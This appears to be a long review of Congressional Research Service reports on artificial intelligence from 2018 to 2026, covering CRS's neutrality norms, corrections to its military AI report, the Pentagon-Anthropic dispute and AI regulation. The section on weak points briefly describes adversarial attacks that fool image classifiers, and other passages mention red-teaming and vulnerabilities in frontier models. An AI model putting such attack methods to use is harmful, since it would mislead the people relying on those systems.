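# Congressional Research Service reports on artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2025

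## What the Congressional Research Service is and how its AI reports are made

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is the part of the Library of Congress that does research for Members and committees of the United States Congress. Its analysts, attorneys and librarians work for both parties and both chambers. They answer confidential requests and write reports that every congressional office can read. In April 2018 CRS gave Congress a report on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. By November 2026 CRS listed 75 products on AI, from two-page primers on autonomous weapons to long reports on data centers' electricity use.

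Congress created the Congressional Research Service (CRS) in 1914 as the Legislative Reference Service. According to CRS's own history, for more than 50 years its staff mainly supplied facts and publications and passed on others' research. A 1970 law gave the service its present name and broader duties. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires CRS to help committees "without partisan bias" to analyze and evaluate bills, so they can decide whether a proposal is advisable and estimate its probable results. It also requires the Librarian of Congress to grant CRS "complete research independence", according to the official text on GovInfo.

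That wording does not forbid recommendations. CRS makes none because the committees decide, and because its managers fear that taking positions would lose it the support of one party or the other. The idea of withholding recommendations is older than CRS. In *Oversight of the Congressional Research Service*, Fisher (2019) recounts a 1945 hearing at which Ernest Griffith, director of the old reference service, promised studies "without bias and without recommendations". Luther Evans, the chief assistant librarian, objected that an expert sometimes has to give an opinion, as a physician gives a diagnosis. Griffith then agreed that the specialists could state an opinion along with their reasons.

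The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which also works for Congress, does make recommendations, many of them to executive agencies. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown (2026) told senators that agencies use GAO's work to improve their operations. GovWin's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* covers one AI case, in which GAO recommended that four agencies, including the Defense Department, change their AI policies so that staff collect and share lessons from AI purchases. A CRS analyst writing on the same subject would describe the purchasing rules and set out what Congress could require. GAO has also published technology assessments since 2002, a form that the Office of Technology Assessment pioneered before Congress defunded it in the 1990s.

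### Product types, review and revision

Duke Law's *Sources for CRS Reports* (2019) distinguishes four written products. The CRS Report is the longest, and its number begins with R. An In Focus (IF) is a primer of about two pages. An Insight (IN) is a short note on a current event. In a Legal Sidebar (LSB), CRS attorneys briefly examine a legal development. CRS also makes videos, podcasts and infographics.

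Analysts start most reports on their own initiative and some at the request of congressional staff, according to *What is a CRS report?*, a page on the independent archive EveryCRSReport. Peers, supervisors, division managers and a central Review Office then read the draft, according to the CRS employees' union president's 2019 testimony to a House committee, quoted in *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter First Branch Forecast.

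CRS has made little use of AI tools in writing its reports. CRS director Robert Newlen told House appropriators that staff needed prior approval to use ChatGPT or similar tools in their work for Congress (*Statement of Robert Randolph Newlen*, 2024). CRS has tried AI on a narrower task, summarizing bills. Over two years it tested six models on about 1,000 bills, and less than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Because the test took so long, some of the models must have been out of date by the time the director reported the result, so the figure is a poor guide to what newer models could do.

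Congressional Research Service (CRS) analysts revise a report under its original number, sometimes for years. *Science and Technology Issues for the 119th Congress* (2025), for example, kept the number R48482 when CRS issued a new version on April 2, 2026. The 2026 summary weakens the earlier claim that the advancement of science and technology "drives" economic growth to a claim that it "can drive" growth. A citation to a CRS report therefore needs the date as well as the number, so that readers can tell which version it refers to.

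### How the reports became public

For most of its history, CRS distributed its reports only to Members of Congress, according to the Federal Depository Library Program's *CRS Reports in Scope of the FDLP*, although copies regularly became public. For example, Aftergood (2018) directed readers to the 2018 national security report in *Pentagon Pursues Artificial Intelligence* on May 1 of that year, months before CRS had a public website.

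The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2018 (P.L. 115-141) ended the restriction. The act covers final written work that CRS makes available to Congress generally on its internal network (Justia, *Equal access to Congressional Research Service Reports*, 2021). It excludes confidential work and older reports that were no longer on that network when the law took effect (PolicyRisk). The public site opened on September 18, 2018 with 628 reports (The Washington Times, 2018). In March 2025 the Library moved the collection into Congress.gov, its main legislative website (Ferguson, *Improved Public Access to CRS Reports on Congress.gov*, 2025). By January 2026 the collection there had more than 13,500 products (Library of Congress, 2026).

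CRS's public collection still has two gaps, its back catalog and its confidential work. CRS disputes that the law lets it publish the back catalog, according to Schuman, a campaigner for public access who has run EveryCRSReport with Joshua Tauberer since 2016. EveryCRSReport holds more than 22,000 reports and marks the changes between versions, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Library of Congress Publishes Some CRS Reports as HTML and via API*. For AI, the missing back catalog matters less than the confidential work, because most CRS work on AI came after the law. In fiscal 2024 CRS wrote 2,500 confidential memoranda and about 1,000 new reports, according to First Branch Forecast. Anything CRS told an individual office about AI in those memoranda, or in person, stays private unless the office releases it.

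### How a typical report is built

*Artificial Intelligence* (R47644), the Congressional Research Service's overview for the 2023–2024 Congress, follows a common layout. It begins with background on the technology and recent advances, then covers benefits and risks, federal laws already in force, perspectives on regulation, and considerations for Congress. In the section on perspectives, a CRS analyst typically attributes one argument to "proponents" and the reply to "opponents", and seldom judges between them. The Congressional Research Service (2025) says its approach "examines all sides of an issue".

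Congressional Research Service reports present options for Congress at the end. The summary of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by the analyst Laurie Harris, includes several. Congress might address potential risks, for instance through transparency and accountability requirements. It might give federal agencies the authority or direction to support domestic AI development through public-private partnerships and resources for research and education. It might also take part in international efforts to harmonize AI governance. Harris adds that such efforts "may need to frequently evolve" or include periodic review.

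The passage shows a Member what kinds of action are available. Harris does not rank them there or discuss whether transparency rules have reduced any harm where governments have tried them. The options also address different concerns. A Member worried about unsafe products will start with the first, and one worried about losing a technological race will start with the second. Harris leaves that choice to the reader. The remark about periodic review comes closest to advice, but it would apply to almost any law on a fast-moving technology.

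### The lists of AI products

CRS keeps an index of its AI work, and successive versions give a rough measure of how coverage grew. The index began as Insight IN12458, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and by April 2026 it had become a full report, R48909, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table compares the February 2025 version, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with the update of November 20, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A video and its podcast version are counted as one product.

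| Product type | February 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CRS Report | 14 | 19 |
| In Focus | 8 | 27 |
| Insight | 4 | 7 |
| Legal Sidebar | 4 | 8 |
| Video, podcast or infographic | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 42 | 75 |

Two-page primers account for more than half of the growth, while the number of long reports rose by only five. A congressional aide in late 2026 could therefore find a CRS product on many more AI subjects than before, but it would usually be brief.

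The subjects changed as well. In February 2025, the heading "AI and Other Sectors" covered health care, patents, biology and the wider economy. By November 2026, each of those had its own group, with labor added to economics. The largest new group is infrastructure, with ten products, most of them on data centers and their demand for power and water. No title in the earlier list mentions data centers. Other additions cover topics in the news, such as a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents, and chatbots as companions.

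Only 20 of the 42 entries on the older list remain on the newer one. CRS dropped all four products on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Both lists are also selective. Neither includes the 2018 national security report, and no title in either mentions export controls, although CRS has written repeatedly about controls on AI chips.

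Kelley Sayler and Laurie Harris appear often as authors. Sayler covers defense and is a named author of eight products in the November 2026 list, including the primers on US policy on lethal autonomous weapons and on international talks about them, and the long report on emerging military technologies. Harris, an analyst in science and technology policy, covers AI in general and is a named author of eleven, including the primers on generative AI (models that produce new text, images or code) and on the Chinese company DeepSeek. She also compiled the index in *Artificial intelligence* (Harris and Roan, 2026) with Rachael Roan, a senior research librarian. Specialists cover narrower subjects, such as biology (Todd Kuiken) and finance (Paul Tierno).

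### Evidence of use by Congress

In fiscal 2023, CRS answered more than 76,000 requests from Congress and supported almost every Member and committee office, Newlen testified. That year CRS also issued close to 1,200 new products and revised more than 1,800 older ones. In fiscal 2016 it answered more than 62,000 requests, according to an annual report quoted in Kosar's *The struggle between objectivity vs. neutrality continues at the Congressional Research Service*. Visits to the internal website seem to have fallen, from over 1.7 million views in 2016 to nearly a million "hits" in 2024, though CRS may not have counted the same thing in both years.

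None of these totals separates AI from other subjects, but Newlen listed AI's intellectual property and privacy concerns among the legal questions on which attorneys advised Congress in 2023. The Committee on House Administration's *AI Flash Reports* mention CRS's research on the implications of AI, which shows attention but is only slight evidence of influence. There appears to be no public count of how often hearings cite the AI reports, and no study of whether any of them changed a bill.

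Better evidence would be hard to collect. According to First Branch Forecast, congressional offices discourage their staff from answering surveys, and few people have sat in those offices to watch how staff look for information. Researchers also can't study the requests made to CRS, because they are confidential. CRS director Karen Donfried promised Members in June 2026 that no one would ever learn what they had asked, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*.

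### The dispute over neutrality

The argument over how far a CRS analyst may go in drawing conclusions took its present form in the winter of 2003–04. Louis Fisher, a senior specialist in the separation of powers, had published an article critical of how Congress decided on war in Iraq. Managers told Fisher that the article violated CRS's policy of "neutrality", a word he had never heard used in that context in 33 years at the agency. In January 2004 the director, Daniel Mulhollan, argued for caution. He wrote that if analysts became known for supporting a position, those on the other side would come to see CRS as "suspect", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *More Turmoil at the Congressional Research Service*. Fisher replied that nobody disputed the need to be nonpartisan, but that an emphasis on balance left little room for expert analysis.

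Kevin Kosar, who worked at CRS from 2003 to 2014, distinguishes a neutral analyst, who reports that some people hold X and others Y, from an objective one, who reports what the facts indicate. In January 2018, CRS staff complained to their leadership in a memorandum, which Kosar also signed, that CRS had become a "neutral compiler of facts and opinions" on controversial topics. The following year, the union president told Congress that reviewers sometimes stopped analysts from combining sources into a new view and had them report only what others had said.

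Fisher's best example is a 1992 GAO estimate that a presidential power to veto single spending items could have saved up to $70 billion over six years. Fisher examined the same data at a senator's request and arrived at $2–3 billion at most, and the head of GAO then conceded that the savings could be "close to zero". A paper that set the two estimates side by side would have given senators the false impression that the question was open. But Fisher also testified eleven times against proposals for such a veto. Mulhollan's warning fits that testimony better than it fits the correction of an estimate, though critics of neutrality tend to defend both.

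The defenders can point to real risks. Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In 2012, CRS withdrew a report on tax policy by the analyst Thomas Hungerford after some Members objected to its conclusions, and later reissued it with softer language but the same conclusions. It is less clear how close CRS itself has come to serious harm. First Branch Forecast reports that House Speaker Newt Gingrich cut its staff by more than 20% in the 1990s, but Kosar maintains that its budget was never axed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service* recounts that Elizabeth Pugh, then general counsel of the Library of Congress, defended the norm of staying out of public controversy after CRS dismissed a division chief over a newspaper article in 2009. Even Schuman, a frequent critic of CRS on public access, called its reports the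 "gold standard" of even-handed analysis in the Federation's coverage of the 2018 law.

Both parties show signs of trusting CRS. At the June 2026 hearing, the Republican chairman, Bryan Steil, spoke of its "critical role" in informed oversight (Committee on House Administration, *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*), and the senior Democrat, Joe Morelle, argued that AI should never replace its analysts. It is harder to show that neutrality produced this trust. Fisher took positions for three decades before 2004 and could recall no Member who declined his help because of them. None of the known quarrels began with a report on AI. They concerned war powers, taxes, the treatment of detainees and, in E&E News's 2018 coverage, climate science.

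## Overview reports built on expert literature and budget figures

Congressional Research Service (CRS) analysts base their overviews of AI mostly on published think-tank studies, hearing transcripts, news stories and budget documents, plus a few interviews. The fullest example is *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (R45178, 2018). A library record lists its first authors as Daniel Hoadley, then an Air Force Fellow at CRS, and Nathan Lucas, then a CRS research manager.

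Kelley Sayler later took over the report, and the cover of the November 2019 version names only Sayler. The handover had probably happened by January 30, 2019. The version of that date has a new footnote on the heading "Introduction", and in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), the footnote in the same place credits Hoadley with the original and Sayler with the updates, without mentioning Lucas.

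### Corrections and additions, 2018 to 2020

Congressional Research Service analysts rewrote much of the report for January 2019 and corrected mistakes, as EveryCRSReport's comparison of the two texts shows. The most serious mistake concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Hoadley and Lucas had written that the Pentagon had delayed developing them "indefinitely on moral grounds", and the claim stood for nine months. According to the revised text, the US military has no such weapons in its inventory, but there are "no legal prohibitions" on developing them. Pentagon directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding, but it does not ban them. The mistake is understandable, since General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking US officer, had told senators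 in 2017 that it was right to keep "the restriction".

Hoadley and Lucas also wrote in the first version that China planned over $150 billion in government funding for AI by 2030. The figure in the Chinese plan was a target for the size of the whole core AI industry, over 150 billion renminbi (about $21.7 billion) by 2020. Together the two errors made the competition look more lopsided than it was, by overstating both China's funding and the limits the United States had placed on itself. In a footnote to the 2020 version, Sayler adds that there is no credible public information on what China spends on military AI.

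A smaller correction concerned an Army project to route spare parts with IBM's Watson software. According to the first version, the software could save up to $100 million a year. Human analysts had already saved about that much by examining 10% of shipping requests, and the Army hoped Watson could examine all of them.

The January 2019 version added sections on deepfakes (realistic forgeries of pictures, sound and video) and on the Pentagon's difficulty in hiring AI specialists. It also covered Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find targets in drone footage, after Google employees objected. It presented bias in AI systems, barely mentioned in 2018, as an issue for Congress to consider. It dropped references to an open letter from Elon Musk and other technology leaders warning of autonomous weapons, and to a program that had beaten four people at poker.

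### Spending figures and the missing definition

Each version has a newer figure for the Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI.

| Version | Latest figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Just over $600 million, fiscal 2016 | AI |
| January 2019 | Over $800 million, fiscal 2017 | AI contracts |
| November 2019 | $927 million, fiscal 2020 | AI |
| November 2020 | $2.5 billion, fiscal 2021 (proposed) | AI and autonomy |

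These figures do not all measure the same thing, although Sayler writes that spending has "grown" from the first to the last. The earliest comes from the data firm Govini, which counted contracts. The last comes from a budget request and includes autonomous systems, as Sayler notes in parentheses. Some of the apparent near-tripling in a single year therefore reflects the broader scope, but the report does not give enough information to tell how much.

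The Pentagon's budget had no separate line for AI, so AI funding was scattered among larger programs with general titles. In 2018 Hoadley and Lucas suggested that Congress might create such a line. The Congressional Research Service's January 2019 version adds a caution that a dedicated line could produce "false precision", because AI is usually one part of a bigger system.

There was also no agreement on what to count as AI. A 2018 law required the Secretary of Defense to define the term by August 13, 2019. Three months after that deadline, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) reported that "no official U.S. government definition of AI yet exists". The Federation of American Scientists highlighted this finding when it covered the update. The law did contain a five-part working definition, one part of which covers any artificial system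 "designed to act rationally".

A year later the sentence remained, and Sayler added evidence that the gap mattered. The Pentagon's inspector general had found that each military service used a different definition of AI, and that people within the same service sometimes disagreed. These differences also make the report's figure of more than 600 active AI projects less reliable, because the total depends on what each office chose to call AI.

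### Military uses and weak points

The 2020 version covers seven military uses: intelligence, logistics, cyber operations, information operations, command and control, vehicles, and lethal autonomous weapons. In intelligence, the main argument for AI is that analysts have far more material than they can review. A defense source told a trade magazine that the military had over 11,000 drones, each recording more than three football seasons' worth of video a day. In cyber defense, older tools search for known malicious code, so an attacker can evade them by changing a small part of it. A trained system looks for unusual activity across the network instead. AI-operated vehicles often appeal because they cost less. Some analysts estimate that Sea Hunter, an unmanned ship for tracking submarines, costs about $20,000 a day to run, compared with $700,000 for a destroyer.

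Sayler presents speed as both an advantage and a danger. Machines can react much faster than people, so a military that uses them gains an edge, which pushes its rivals to use them too. Combat may then move too fast for commanders to follow or stop. Some analysts also fear that speed would favor whoever strikes first. Scale is also both an advantage and a danger, because a swarm of cheap drones could overwhelm an F-35 fighter, which helps small states and armed groups as much as it helps the United States.

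The report bases its account of unreliability on experiments. In one, researchers added a faint pattern, invisible to people, to a photograph of a panda, and an image-recognition program labeled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Copies of the same software can all fail at once and in the same way, whereas people usually make mistakes one at a time and in different ways.

A related problem is that developers often cannot tell how a program reaches its answers. Researchers who examined a program for spotting curtains found that it looked first for a bed, because most of the training pictures with curtains showed bedrooms. A soldier using such a system cannot easily judge when to trust it, and military testers cannot check its reasoning before they approve it.

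An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Researchers made a vehicle's software classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by sticking a few pieces of tape on the sign, though they had access to the software and its training data. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later made an image classifier label a picture of machine guns as a helicopter without such access, under conditions closer to those an enemy would face. An enemy could also steal software and run it at once, whereas a country that stole the plans for an F-35 would need years to build one.

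The 2018 and 2020 versions both put the year image recognition surpassed human performance at 2010, about five years too early, but the warnings still apply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that safeguards on the most advanced models were improving, but that it had found "vulnerabilities in every system" it tested. Those models are far more capable than the image classifiers of 2017 and face different attacks, but they are still vulnerable.

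### China and Russia

Sayler calls China "by far" the United States' closest competitor in AI. Few barriers separate China's companies, universities, armed forces and government, so the state can steer research and use civilian technology. Chinese investors also put an estimated $1.3 billion into US AI companies between 2010 and 2017, which may have given China lawful access to useful technology. But analysts described Chinese research funding as wasteful and often corrupt. China had overtaken the United States in the number of AI papers but ranked 34th in the world by how often other researchers cited them. Chinese officers, who mistrust their subordinates, might be slow to trust machines too. China's lack of recent combat experience could be a handicap or could leave its planners freer to try new ideas.

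Russia was well behind both countries. No Russian company appeared on a 2020 list of the 100 leading AI startups, and Russia's military budget fluctuated, although the country aimed to make 30% of its military equipment robotic by 2025. Some analysts argued that Russia had still caused serious disruption in cyberspace, even though it had never led in internet technology either.

Eight of the China section's 26 footnotes cite a single paper, Elsa Kania's 2017 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They support the points about military culture, the merging of civilian and military research, and China's fear of falling a generation behind. Kania was a well-informed specialist and may have been right on all of them. But because the section reads like a summary of a broad literature, a member of Congress could easily mistake one researcher's reading for a widely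 shared view.

### Forecasts of the effect on war

The report ends with three views of how much AI will change combat. The first is that the effect will be small, because safety problems prove insoluble, research stalls or the military services resist change. CRS found almost nobody who expected this in the long run. Most analysts held the second view, that AI will make existing weapons and procedures faster and more efficient while people remain in charge. The third is that AI will revolutionize combat. People who hold this view expect that whoever handles information best will win, that people will move away from the fighting, and that large numbers of cheap systems will replace a few expensive ones. Some of them welcome this, while others fear that people will lose control of events.

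Sayler updated the budgets and programs in 2020, but not the forecasts. Their sources in the November 2020 version all date from January 2018 or earlier, including one from 2009. The forecasts therefore reflect what informed people thought in early 2018. In 2018, "some experts" believed that the current family of algorithms would reach its full potential "in another 10 years". The 2020 version repeats the phrase, which makes the predicted date more than two years later, although nobody had made a new prediction. The footnote refers to CRS's discussions with one Pentagon official, whom CRS had interviewed in October 2017.

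Both versions of the report state that AI "has not yet entered the combat arena in a serious way". This was already hard to reconcile with the report's own summary, which notes the use of AI in operations in Iraq and Syria, and by 2026 it was out of date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the US military reportedly used Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes an "AI-first" approach to warfare "from Iran to Venezuela".

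The other statement concerns general AI, meaning systems with human-level intelligence across a broad range of tasks. Every version from 2018 to 2020 states that experts "generally" agree such systems are "many decades" away, and classifies all existing systems as narrow. The support for this claim of agreement is thin. In the 2020 version, the footnote is an "Ibid." that refers to a Pentagon guide for non-technical managers, but the order of the notes suggests that it originally referred to a 2016 White House report.

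Six years later, Congressional Research Service analysts defined the most advanced models as "general-purpose" and listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to only about 50 partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The claim that all AI is narrow no longer holds, and the estimate of "many decades" looks far too long, though people can still argue over whether a model like Mythos Preview matches human intelligence across the board.

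Congress could not have foreseen this from a survey of the literature. Such a survey can show how opinion was divided at a certain date, but the number of experts who hold a view is weak evidence that the view is right, especially when they have all read the same few studies. The popularity of the middle forecast doesn't help either, because almost any outcome short of a revolution or complete failure would fit it.

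### The civilian overviews

Laurie Harris wrote the civilian counterparts to this military report. The first, *Overview of Artificial Intelligence* (IF10608), dates from October 2017, six months earlier, and Sayler refers readers to it for a general introduction. In the May 2021 report *Artificial Intelligence: Background, Selected Issues, and Policy Considerations* (R46795), Harris treated safety partly as a benefit, since AI could protect people in dangerous occupations. She also described problems, including systems that amplify bias or cannot fully explain their decisions. Sayler raises both concerns about military AI.

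After the public release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, CRS issued an overview in August 2023 (R47644) and a primer on generative AI the same year (IF12426), which it revised in April 2025. By 2023, the systems Congress was asking about could write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, so an overview that sorted AI into separate narrow tasks would have been of little use.

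### From the weapons primer to the Anthropic dispute

CRS also covered military AI in short primers. Its 2019 *Defense Primer* on emerging technologies lists AI and lethal autonomous weapons as separate categories, alongside hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons, biotechnology and quantum technology. Sayler's primer on US policy toward autonomous weapons (IF11150) explains what Directive 3000.09 requires.

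That explanation became urgent in February 2026. The Pentagon had asked AI companies to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Two weeks later CRS issued the first version of its Insight *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

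The Insight's account of the directive closely follows Sayler's primer. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service update of April 21, this means a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then choose and attack targets without anyone approving each attack.

In January 2019, R45178 corrected its original statement that the Pentagon had ruled out autonomous weapons. If that statement had been true, Anthropic's refusal would have had little effect on the military. Because no law forbids these weapons, "all lawful purposes" could include them. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model in such weapons, so the dispute was about what it might do later.

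R45178 had anticipated part of this when it described technology companies that avoided military work on ethical grounds, with Google as the main example. Anthropic, by contrast, already supplied the Pentagon under a contract worth up to $200 million and wanted to limit how the Pentagon used its product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense but said that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to run them. The Insight explains what the law allowed, but it gives no test results for or against Amodei's judgment that would help a Member assess it.

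CRS says Congress could write the directive's requirements into law, demand more notice of how the Pentagon uses AI, withhold money for certain uses, or wait for the courts. Members had already introduced bills. One from Senator Elissa Slotkin would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to authorize a nuclear launch, and from carrying out lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorization, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication.

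A second CRS product, an In Focus (IF13217) first published on May 5, 2026, covers the effects on competition. The direct loss to Anthropic looked small because the Pentagon contract was worth far less than the company's annual revenue, which it projected from current sales at $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion in May. The larger risk was that customers or investors would leave, and some defense contractors did stop using Claude. But the publicity also helped make Claude the most popular free app in Apple's US store.

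The October update of the In Focus describes two separate lawsuits over two different statutes. That makes it unlikely that a federal appeals court in Washington undid a California judge's order in Anthropic's favor when it denied the company's request on April 8, as the Insight of April 21 states. In August the California judge permanently blocked one of the two risk designations, along with Hegseth's order that other defense contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. In September the appeals court upheld the other designation, so the Pentagon may still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems.

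## Reports that interpret executive orders, statutes and state laws

When CRS analysts explain an executive order or a law, readers can check the explanation against the text. These reports are therefore more reliable than surveys of expert opinion, at least until the rule is repealed. Congress can learn from them who must do what, and by when. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether anyone complied with the rule or whether it reduced any harm.

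### The guide to the 2023 executive order

In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (R47843), Harris and Jaikaran (2023) summarized E.O. 14110, President Biden's order on AI. They counted more than 100 actions for over 50 federal entities and sorted them into eight areas: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, bias and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership.

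The guide is mostly tables. Each row gives a task, the agency in charge, the due date and the section of the order. The tables list 27 tasks on safety and security, 29 on the government's own use of AI, and six on privacy. The order also encouraged independent regulators to act but gave them no deadlines, so Harris and Jaikaran describe those requests below the tables.

The main duties for companies came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national security. Under that law, the order told the Commerce Department to require reports from two groups by January 28, 2024. Companies developing "dual-use" models, meaning broadly trained models that could pose serious security risks, had to report on training, testing and data ownership. Owners of very large computing facilities had to report the facilities' locations and computing power. Commerce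 also had to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreigners who trained AI on American machines.

The guide changed little in its first months. In the April 3, 2024, version, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) replaced a draft White House memorandum on agencies' use of AI with the final one and dropped the expired deadline for public comments. The counts stayed the same. By then, the due dates for six of the 27 safety tasks had passed, including the one for company reports, but the tables have no column showing whether agencies finished the work.

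In December 2023, Sayler and Alexandra Neenan, also of CRS, published a short companion, *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) (IN12286). The executive order required the Defense Department to test AI tools that find weaknesses in national security software, commission a study of AI and biosecurity, and recommend ways to fill gaps in AI talent, including by hiring certain noncitizens.

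Neenan and Sayler also give more legal detail about the company reports than the main guide does. They write that the duty to report "most likely" rests on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to compel companies to provide information. The reports would include the results of red-teaming, or structured testing to find a system's flaws. The analyst Michael Klare argued that poor results might deter the Pentagon from buying a model, even though the order did not forbid the purchase.

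The Insight ends by noting that a president can rescind an earlier president's orders and that Congress could write parts of this one into law. Congress did not write the reporting duties into law, and President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, 13 months after the Insight and before some of the deadlines in the guide. Agencies had until January 22, for instance, to review federal data that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks. In its February index, the Congressional Research Service (2025) listed its products on the order under a heading marked "rescinded".

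### The computing threshold

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the order's reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). An operation is a single step of arithmetic. Analysts usually count floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which use numbers with a decimal point, but the order also counted whole-number operations. The threshold was a way to identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, before anyone had tested them.

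The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵, a tenth of the American order's, and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risks". The model's developer must keep assessing and reducing those risks and must report serious incidents, whereas the American order only required companies to give the government information.

A common estimate of training compute multiplies a model's parameters (its adjustable values) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve it. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

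6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁵

This model falls 10% short of the American line but is nine times the European one. Training it on two trillion more tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶ and trigger the American duty, although the model would probably behave much the same. Some models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and the estimate should count only that part. If the example model used 50 billion parameters per token, its total would be 4.5 × 10²⁴, below both lines. The threshold is easy to apply but is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

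In 2023 and 2024, Harris and Jaikaran noted that the American threshold was higher than the computing power behind most models in use. In a footnote, they cited researchers who called it "more than any model trained to date". The order was no longer in force by June 2025, when the Congressional Research Service published *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (R48555). By then, numerous models had passed 10²⁵ and one, Grok-3 from Elon Musk's xAI, had passed 10²⁶, according to figures Laurie Harris took from the research group Epoch AI.

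Harris writes that technology-specific rules such as these thresholds might make oversight more targeted, but might also be too rigid to keep up with new risks, even in the short term. Harris does not mention here that the order partly addressed this rigidity by requiring Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly, as the Congressional Research Service Insight had noted. Regular updates could have changed the thresholds, but they would not have solved the problem of using computing power as a proxy for danger.

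### What Congress had enacted by mid-2025

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reports that of the hundreds of bills mentioning AI introduced in Congress since 2017, fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense bills, and none of the 30 or so created broad powers to regulate AI or banned any use of it. Harris considers the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 "arguably the most expansive", but it mainly set up offices, committees and research programs. It also defined AI in federal statute. CRS's military reports had noted in 2019 and 2020 that the country lacked such a definition. Harris still reports that no single definition is widely accepted, and suggests that Congress could supply a common one because states may use their own.

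Other laws concern the government's own AI. For example, agencies must list their uses of it, and by January 2025 they had reported more than 1,990. Harris gives some evidence of how well agencies have complied, citing the Government Accountability Office. In December 2023 the office made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies so that they would fully carry out federal AI requirements, and 31 were still open in May 2025.

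Harris groups proposals by what they would regulate. Some apply to the technology itself, through a computing threshold or a required label on AI output. Others apply to a particular use of the technology in any industry. For example, the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have made large companies assess automated systems that affect people's access to jobs, housing or financial services. A law on automated systems avoids having to define AI, but critics pointed out that smaller companies also sell such systems, including to state and local governments. Other bills cover a single sector, such as finance, elections or health care. Many of the bills called for voluntary guidelines or reports on companies' own tests rather than bans or independent checks.

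Agencies can also apply older laws to AI. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission took action against the drugstore chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition on customers, and the company agreed to a settlement barring it from using the technology for five years. Congress could rely on these laws, but few agencies published full answers when the White House asked them in 2020 what powers they had over AI, and Harris suggests that Congress might ask them again.

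### The comparison with Europe and China

The United Kingdom had no general AI statute. Its government expected existing regulators to follow five principles, including fairness and accountability. A bill in the House of Lords would have created a central AI authority.

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans some uses, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan need an assessment before sale and monitoring afterward, while spam filters face no requirements. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Some critics said the act did too little to protect fundamental rights, and others said it cost companies too much. Meta and Apple reportedly held back some AI products from Europe, citing this and other EU rules.

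China had separate rules for deepfakes and for public generative AI services, but its legislature was not considering a broad AI law. Some analysts called the rules restrictive, while one legal scholar argued that they "offer little protective value to the Chinese public" and signal support for the industry.

This comparison showed which options other governments had chosen but could not show which ones worked. Most of the AI Act's provisions had not yet taken effect. China's rules were in force, but its companies also had heavy state support, which Harris suggests may have offset the burden of regulation. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence about whether strict rules slow innovation.

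Harris also notes that developers still lack reliable, scalable methods for making AI systems follow human goals and values, a problem that no choice among these laws would solve. The report covers this in one sentence and cites only a World Economic Forum article. The point deserved more space, because a law that requires AI systems to behave safely can work only if someone knows how to make them do so.

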